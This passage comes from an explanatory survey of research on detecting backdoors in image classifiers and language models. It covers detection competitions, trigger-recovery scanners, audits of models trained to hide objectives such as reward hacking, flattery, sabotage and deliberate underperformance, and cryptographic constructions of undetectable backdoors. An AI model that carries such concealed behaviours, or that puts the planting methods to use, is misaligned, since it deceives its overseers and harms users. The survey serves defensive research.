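| Tell trojaned networks from clean ones (guessing scores 50) | 99.98 | 73.7 |
| Name the trojan's target class | 98.6% | 55.7% |
| Mark the trigger's position and shape | 28.4% | 6.6% |

The score in the last row is the area shared by the predicted and true patches divided by their combined area. If both patches were the same size, a score of 28.4 percent would mean less than half of each overlapped the other. The entrants did not even have to say what the patch looked like, although the patches were random colored pixels with nothing meaningful to recognize.

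The near-perfect detection scores also depended on training the detectors on many labeled examples of clean and trojaned networks. But in the final round, two teams perfectly separated clean networks from trojaned ones that another team's method had made especially hard to detect.

False alarms were a persistent problem in TrojAI, partly because clean networks can have trojan-like faults, which Reese and colleagues call "natural trojans". One clean network performed very differently on images of military facilities taken between 8 and 9 in the morning than on those taken at other times, though the researchers had picked the hour with the largest difference. Recovering a trigger does not always establish whether someone implanted it. If a tool correctly identified a fork as the trigger for "cicada", someone could have relabeled the photos, or the training data could have contained that association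 by accident.

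## Finding hidden triggers and objectives in language models

Gradient descent can adjust an image patch in small steps, but it can't adjust text this way because there is nothing halfway between two tokens. A vocabulary of 32,000 tokens allows about 3 × 10^22 five-token triggers and 4 × 10^67 fifteen-token triggers.

The hidden response is also harder to guess. An inspector can check a classifier's 1,000 classes one at a time, but a language model's response could be any text or a general tendency, such as writing insecure code. Some triggers are topics or situations with no fixed wording. Until the trigger appears, the model may behave just like a clean one.

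Inspecting a suspicious model can involve three separate tasks:

- detecting that someone has tampered with it;
- recovering the trigger;
- describing the hidden behavior.

Success at one of these tasks does not guarantee success at the others. In a 2023 competition, contestants knew the hidden responses from the start but still could not recover the triggers.

### Strings that work but are not the trigger

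That competition was the language-model edition of the Trojan Detection Challenge. According to *Trojan Detection in Large Language Models* (Maloyan, Verma and colleagues, 2024), the organizers implanted 1,000 triggers in a Pythia model, ten for each of 100 harmful outputs. Contestants received all 100 outputs and the triggers for 20 of them, and had to find the triggers for the other 80.

The organizers scored each entry on whether its strings produced the right output and on how closely they matched the planted triggers. If Y is the set of planted triggers for an output and X is the set of guesses, the second score is

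(1/|Y|) · Σ_(y∈Y) max_(x∈X) BLEU(x, y)

where BLEU measures how many short runs of words two texts share. The table gives results for the smaller of the two models in the competition.

| Method | Match with the harmful output | Match with the planted triggers |
|---|---|---|
| Five standard methods | 3–36% | 8–13% |
| Winning team | 98.7% | 16.7% |
| Random sentences resembling the known triggers | – | 14–17% |

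The winning team used a gradient search that replaces tokens one at a time and did not rely on any explanation of how the trojans worked. The strings it found could make the model produce almost any of the harmful outputs, but they were no closer to the planted triggers than random sentences were.

*Takeaways from the NeurIPS 2023 Trojan Detection Competition* (Straznickas, Thompson and Sklar, 2024) describes one team's search for triggers that the organizers had planted in a language model. When the team started the search at a planted trigger, the search usually moved to a different string that produced the same output more reliably. Only about a third of the planted triggers were points where the search could find no improvement, so a search for the most effective string would not stop at the others. The team tried to work out mechanistically what the organizers had done to the model,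 but failed because the organizers had also trained it to resist standard searches.

One observation does suggest that the trojans share some internal structure. Starting from a known trigger for one output made it much faster to find a string that produced an unrelated output, sometimes in only one to three steps. Straznickas and colleagues could not explain this, and say they would start there if they continued the work.

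A string that produces a harmful output is therefore weak evidence about what someone implanted. It may not even show that anyone tampered with the model, because this kind of search can also force unwanted outputs from ordinary models. The contestants also had advantages that a real inspector would probably lack, including the original model and the full list of harmful outputs.

### Comparing several poisoned models

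A 2024 contest at SaTML, which also hosted the image competition, had better results. *Competition Report* (Rando, Croce and colleagues, 2024) describes how the organizers trained five copies of Llama-2 to refuse harmful requests, but poisoned a quarter of the training data so that adding a secret string to any request switched the refusals off. Contestants had to find a string for each model that made its answers as harmful as possible, as judged by a separate scoring model.

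The total score was 12.0 without any trigger and −37.7 with the planted ones, where lower means more harmful. The best of the 12 entries reached −33.4, which is 91 percent of the way from the first score to the second. The runner-up reached −29.7 and found one trigger exactly and another except for its last character. For one model, the winning team found a string that shared no tokens with the planted trigger but led to more harmful answers than the trigger did.

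Both teams reasoned that training would change the vectors for the trigger's tokens more than usual, because those tokens appeared so often in the poisoned data. They compared the token vectors of the five models and kept the tokens whose vectors differed most. For four of the models, the winning team had 33 to 62 candidates left. With 62 tokens, there are about 900 million possible five-token strings, compared with 3 × 10^22 for the whole vocabulary.

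This method relies on how the poisoning changed the weights, not on how the model processes the trigger. It also needs several models that started out identical, which the organizers consider unlikely in practice. The entrants who succeeded on images had a similar advantage because they could compare the trojaned network with a clean one. Rando and colleagues received no entry that relied solely on mechanistic interpretability.

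### Recovering a trigger that the model has memorized

Microsoft researchers have since built a scanner that needs only the suspect model. It targets "sleeper agents", models that behave well until a trigger appears. Evan Hubinger and others showed in 2024 that such behavior can survive safety training. An ordinary malware scan would also miss the behavior, because the attacker hides it in the weights and not in executable code, as Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) explains.

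The scanner relies on two observations from *The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026). Poisoned models tend to memorize the examples used to poison them, and they process a trigger differently from ordinary text. The scanner works in four steps.

1. It gives the model only the formatting that normally comes before a user's message, and collects 510 outputs under different sampling settings. Many of these resemble training examples, including poisoned ones.
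2. It looks for pieces of text that recur in the outputs.
3. It puts each candidate x in front of ordinary prompts and calculates a weighted sum of three measures, γL_attn + δL_ent + ζL_div, averaged over the prompts.
4. It tests whether any of the ten candidates with the lowest sums clearly changes the model's behavior.

L_attn is the average attention from the prompt to the candidate. It tends to be low for a real trigger, because the trigger's tokens attend mainly to one another and the rest of the prompt attends little to them. L_ent is low when the model's next-token predictions become unusually certain, and L_div is low when the model's normal answer becomes unlikely. Only L_attn uses the model's internal activations; the other two use its output probabilities.

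The scanner detected 36 of 41 models (88 percent) that give one fixed response to a trigger, and flagged none of 13 clean models. Thirteen clean models are too few to establish a low false-positive rate, since a scanner that wrongly flags one clean model in ten would still have about a 25 percent chance of flagging none of the 13.

The scanner also detected five of six models that write insecure code when triggered. The final step for these models used a program that counts security flaws, so the inspector has to decide in advance what kind of misbehavior to measure. For one of the five, the recovered string did not resemble the planted trigger but still more than doubled the rate of insecure code. Bullwinkel and colleagues count this as a success, which is reasonable for a scanner, although the string would have scored poorly in the 2023 competition. They also found that part of a trigger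 is often enough to set off the behavior, so a scanner may not need the exact string.

An attacker could train the model to respond only to the complete trigger, which would make partial matches less useful. The method also depends on memorization and was tested mainly with fixed strings.

### Triggers that depend on meaning

*Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (Haselhorst, Flek and Mai, 2026) reports a test of Microsoft's approach on a model with a trigger defined by meaning. The model responds with a quotation from Voldemort when a user writes obsessively about Harry Potter, but not when someone merely mentions the books. The test found only weak evidence that the model had memorized its poisoned data.

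Their own method trains a clean model to reproduce the suspect's activations on roughly 10,000 ordinary prompts. These prompts are unlikely to include the trigger, so the copy should learn the suspect's normal behavior but not the hidden one. The score for a new prompt x is

s(x) = Σ_l (1 − cos(h_l(x), h′_l(x)))

where h_l and h′_l are the two models' activation vectors at layer l, and cos is their cosine similarity. A high score means that the suspect is doing something the copy did not learn.

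The Harry Potter trigger scored about 204 standard deviations above the average for ordinary prompts. Prompts that resembled the trigger without setting it off scored about 3.7 standard deviations above that average. These prompts matter because an inspector who doesn't know the trigger is more likely to have a similar prompt than the trigger itself.

To test this, the researchers ranked 518 groups of prompts, three of which related to this backdoor. On a scale where 1 means the most relevant groups come first, the ranking scored 0.78, compared with 0.18 for a random order. For a sleeper agent with a fixed string, it scored only 0.40, compared with 0.17. An AI model wrote the prompts without knowing about any backdoor, but the researchers specified a few of the related topics by hand because they expected any large collection to include them. An inspector can therefore use the method to find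 a suspicious topic, but not to determine whether someone has tampered with the model.

Qin, Hua and colleagues tried to work backwards from a known hidden action to the situation that triggers it. They searched for a vector that makes the model perform the action when added to its activations, then compared this vector with features from a sparse autoencoder to see what it represents. If the closest feature represented a particular year, for example, the trigger might be text implying that it is that year. An ordinary prompt could then test this guess. This is much closer to deriving an input from an explanation than the competition entries were. The method worked on simple backdoors but failed in more realistic settings.

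Finding a feature that responds to the trigger may not be enough either, because a feature can reliably indicate a behavior without controlling it, as with the attention heads that forecast how networks form questions. In *LLM Forensics*, Antoun, Kulumba and colleagues (2026) studied models that switch from English to French or German after a fixed trigger. Sparse autoencoder features distinguished prompts with the trigger from other prompts almost perfectly, but deleting the features in the attention and neuron blocks rarely stopped the switch, and activating them rarely caused it.

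### Auditing a model for a hidden objective

Some hidden behavior has no secret trigger, so an inspector has to work out what the model tends to do and in which situations. In *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025), Samuel Marks and others turned this into a game. They trained a model to pursue reward hacking, which means getting high scores in ways its developers did not intend, and to conceal that objective. Four teams who did not know the objective then tried to find it, and three succeeded, as Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) report in *AuditBench*.

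Four teams are too few to show which tools determine success, and people can't replay the game once they know the answer, whereas AI agents can repeat it as often as needed. In Bricken, Wang and colleagues (2025), *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, an agent with chat, data analysis and interpretability tools solved the same game in 13 percent of its attempts. It often fixated on an early hypothesis. Running many agents in parallel and combining their findings raised the success rate to 42 percent.

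AuditBench uses such agents to compare tools on 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviors, such as flattering users or favoring Russia's interests in policy discussions. The researchers trained some models on example conversations and others on documents describing the behavior, then trained all of them not to disclose it. An agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5 investigated each model 16 times with each tool and made ten guesses at the end of each run. A run succeeded if any guess was right.

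| Tools available to the agent | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Chat only | 35.5% |
| Chat and continuations of plain text, with generated prompts | 58.0% |
| Chat and having the model write the user's messages, with generated prompts | 53.2% |
| Chat and supplying the start of the model's answer, with generated prompts | 51.6% |
| Chat and steering the activations towards honesty | 22.3% |

The three best tools are black-box tools, which do not use the model's activations. A second AI model generates many varied prompts for each tool. Without these prompts, the three tools did no better than chat alone. Much of their benefit therefore comes from trying more inputs.

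On models with the weaker type of concealment training, the five tools that use activations raised the agents' average success rate from 40.2 to 46.9 percent when the models were trained on documents, but hardly changed it when they were trained on conversations. On models with stronger concealment training, the agents did 3.5 to 3.8 percentage points worse with these tools than with chat alone. Steering towards honesty sometimes made models admit to faults they did not have, so the agents followed false leads.

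Sparse autoencoders gave little benefit overall but helped in one case. A model trained to be skeptical of AI regulation activated features for regulation and criticism of government, which led the agent to ask it about AI policy. The agent found the skepticism in 8 of 16 runs, compared with 1 of 16 using chat alone. But two of the black-box tools found it in 15 of 16 runs.

In another case, the agent failed even though the features pointed to the right topic. The model had learned to cheat on programming problems by writing the test answers into its code, and its features referred to the format of competition problems. The agent asked general questions about puzzles and code but never checked for this kind of cheating. Sheshadri and colleagues call this a "tool-to-agent gap" and expect more capable agents may narrow it.

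The comparison also depends on how the researchers implanted the behaviors. Plain-text continuation worked in 87 percent of runs on models that were trained on documents and given the weaker concealment training, probably because it prompts the model to write more of the same kind of text. On the hardest group of models, no tool beat chat alone by more than 2.1 percentage points. Behavioral tests are not always enough, since black-box access was insufficient to identify deliberately underperforming models in a game that Jordan Taylor and others ran.

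AuditBench doesn't measure false positives, because every model in it has a hidden behavior and the agent always makes ten guesses. *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026) reports a smaller test that included clean models. A human working with an auditing agent examined five models, identified all three that had been trained to sabotage Anthropic, and flagged neither of the two clean ones. But the saboteurs weren't trained to hide their behavior, and two clean models are too few to estimate the false-positive rate well.

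### Backdoors that no efficient test can detect

All of these methods rely on traces that a careful attacker might avoid leaving. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proved that some backdoors leave no trace that any efficient test can find, if certain mathematical problems are as hard as cryptographers believe.

They give the example of a bank that pays another company to train a classifier for loan applications. The company could add a backdoor that approves any application after a tiny change, perhaps in the last digits of the loan amount, and then sell approvals to applicants.

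One version of the backdoor uses a digital signature. Someone with a secret key can sign a message, and anyone with the matching public key can check the signature but not forge one. The company builds this check into the classifier, which treats one part of each application as a message and another part as its signature. If the signature is valid, the classifier gives the answer the company wants.

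The proof assumes only that one-way functions exist, meaning functions that are easy to calculate but hard to reverse. If they do, no efficient method can find a single input on which the altered classifier differs from the original without the secret key, even by reading the weights. The construction does not try to hide the signature check, so an inspector who reads the weights might notice it and know that there is a backdoor, but still be unable to trigger it.

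A different construction hides the existence of the backdoor even from someone who can read all the weights and the training data. It applies to a simple network with one hidden layer,

h(x) = sign(Σ_i w_i cos(2π(g_i · x + b_i)))

An honest trainer draws the vectors g_i at random and learns only the weights w_i. A dishonest one picks a secret vector k and draws each g_i so that g_i · k is close to a whole number plus a half. Since

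cos(2π(a + ½)) = −cos(2πa)

adding k to an input reverses the sign of nearly every term, and with it the classifier's answer. Without k, the vectors look random. Telling them apart from honest ones would require solving a problem called continuous learning with errors. This is at least as hard as certain problems about finding short vectors in lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions), which much of the cryptography meant to withstand quantum computers relies on. A similar backdoor for networks with one layer of ReLUs needs a separate assumption, that it is hard to detect a faint sparse pattern in random data.

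This backdoor is well hidden but easy to copy, because anyone who sees an input before and after the change can subtract one from the other to get k. Seeing examples of the signature backdoor does not help anyone make new ones, but that backdoor is less well hidden. Goldwasser and colleagues left open whether a normally trained model could have a backdoor that is both well hidden and hard to copy.

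The proof that the backdoor is invisible in the weights covers only these simple networks, whose first layer stays random. Modern networks adjust all their layers during training, and the researchers do not show that the backdoor would survive this. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) mentions a later construction by Andis Draguns and others that writes cryptographic operations directly into a transformer's weights. That construction is designed to stop anyone without the key from triggering the backdoor, even if they have access to the weights.

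These results don't show that naturally arising flaws are impossible to find, because the proofs depend on someone choosing a secret key and building the network around it, which ordinary training does not do. Exploiting these backdoors requires the key, whereas anyone may be able to find and exploit a natural adversarial example. The backdoors can also work with much smaller changes to the input. For inputs with d dimensions, the theory of natural adversarial examples suggests changes of size around √d, while the backdoors need only about d^ε for some small ε. With d = 10,000 and ε = 0.1, that is 100 compared with about 2.5, ignoring constants.

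The result limits what an inspector can promise about a model from an untrusted source. Even if some training method always produced networks without adversarial examples, a dishonest trainer could supply one that looks the same but has an adversarial example for every input. If the trainer is hostile, inspection alone cannot meet the hope in *Open Problems* of ruling out deliberate misbehavior for every possible network, though it might still work for a model whose developers controlled the whole training process. Goldwasser and colleagues suggest other defenses, such as verifying the random numbers used in training or adding noise to inputs to disrupt small changes.

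### Why poisoned data cannot hide a trigger in the same way

Most of the backdoors in the competitions and benchmarks came from poisoned training data, and Kaneko proves that such backdoors cannot have the same cryptographic protection. Suppose an attacker can influence training only through the labels on the examples, which mark whether each input should trigger the hidden response. If the rule behind those labels is too hard to learn, the attacker can't implant it. If the model does learn the rule, a defender with equally many labeled examples can recover it by running the same training process.

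Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, using secret rules about lists of 16 numbers. When the rule depended on whether the number in one secret position was large, the attacked models followed it on 86 to 94 percent of new lists, and the defender's models identified triggers with 85 to 93 percent accuracy. When the rule combined all the numbers using secret weights, both rates were about 50 percent, no better than guessing.

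The proof assumes the defender already has labeled examples, which may be the hardest thing to get in practice. So Kaneko also used an existing search method to propose likely triggers and labeled them by running the backdoored model. The hidden rule required several strings to appear together. With up to eight strings, the resulting examples were good enough to recover the rule, though the defender often needed about three times as many as with perfect labels. With ten strings, most runs failed to recover the rule even with 10,000 examples.
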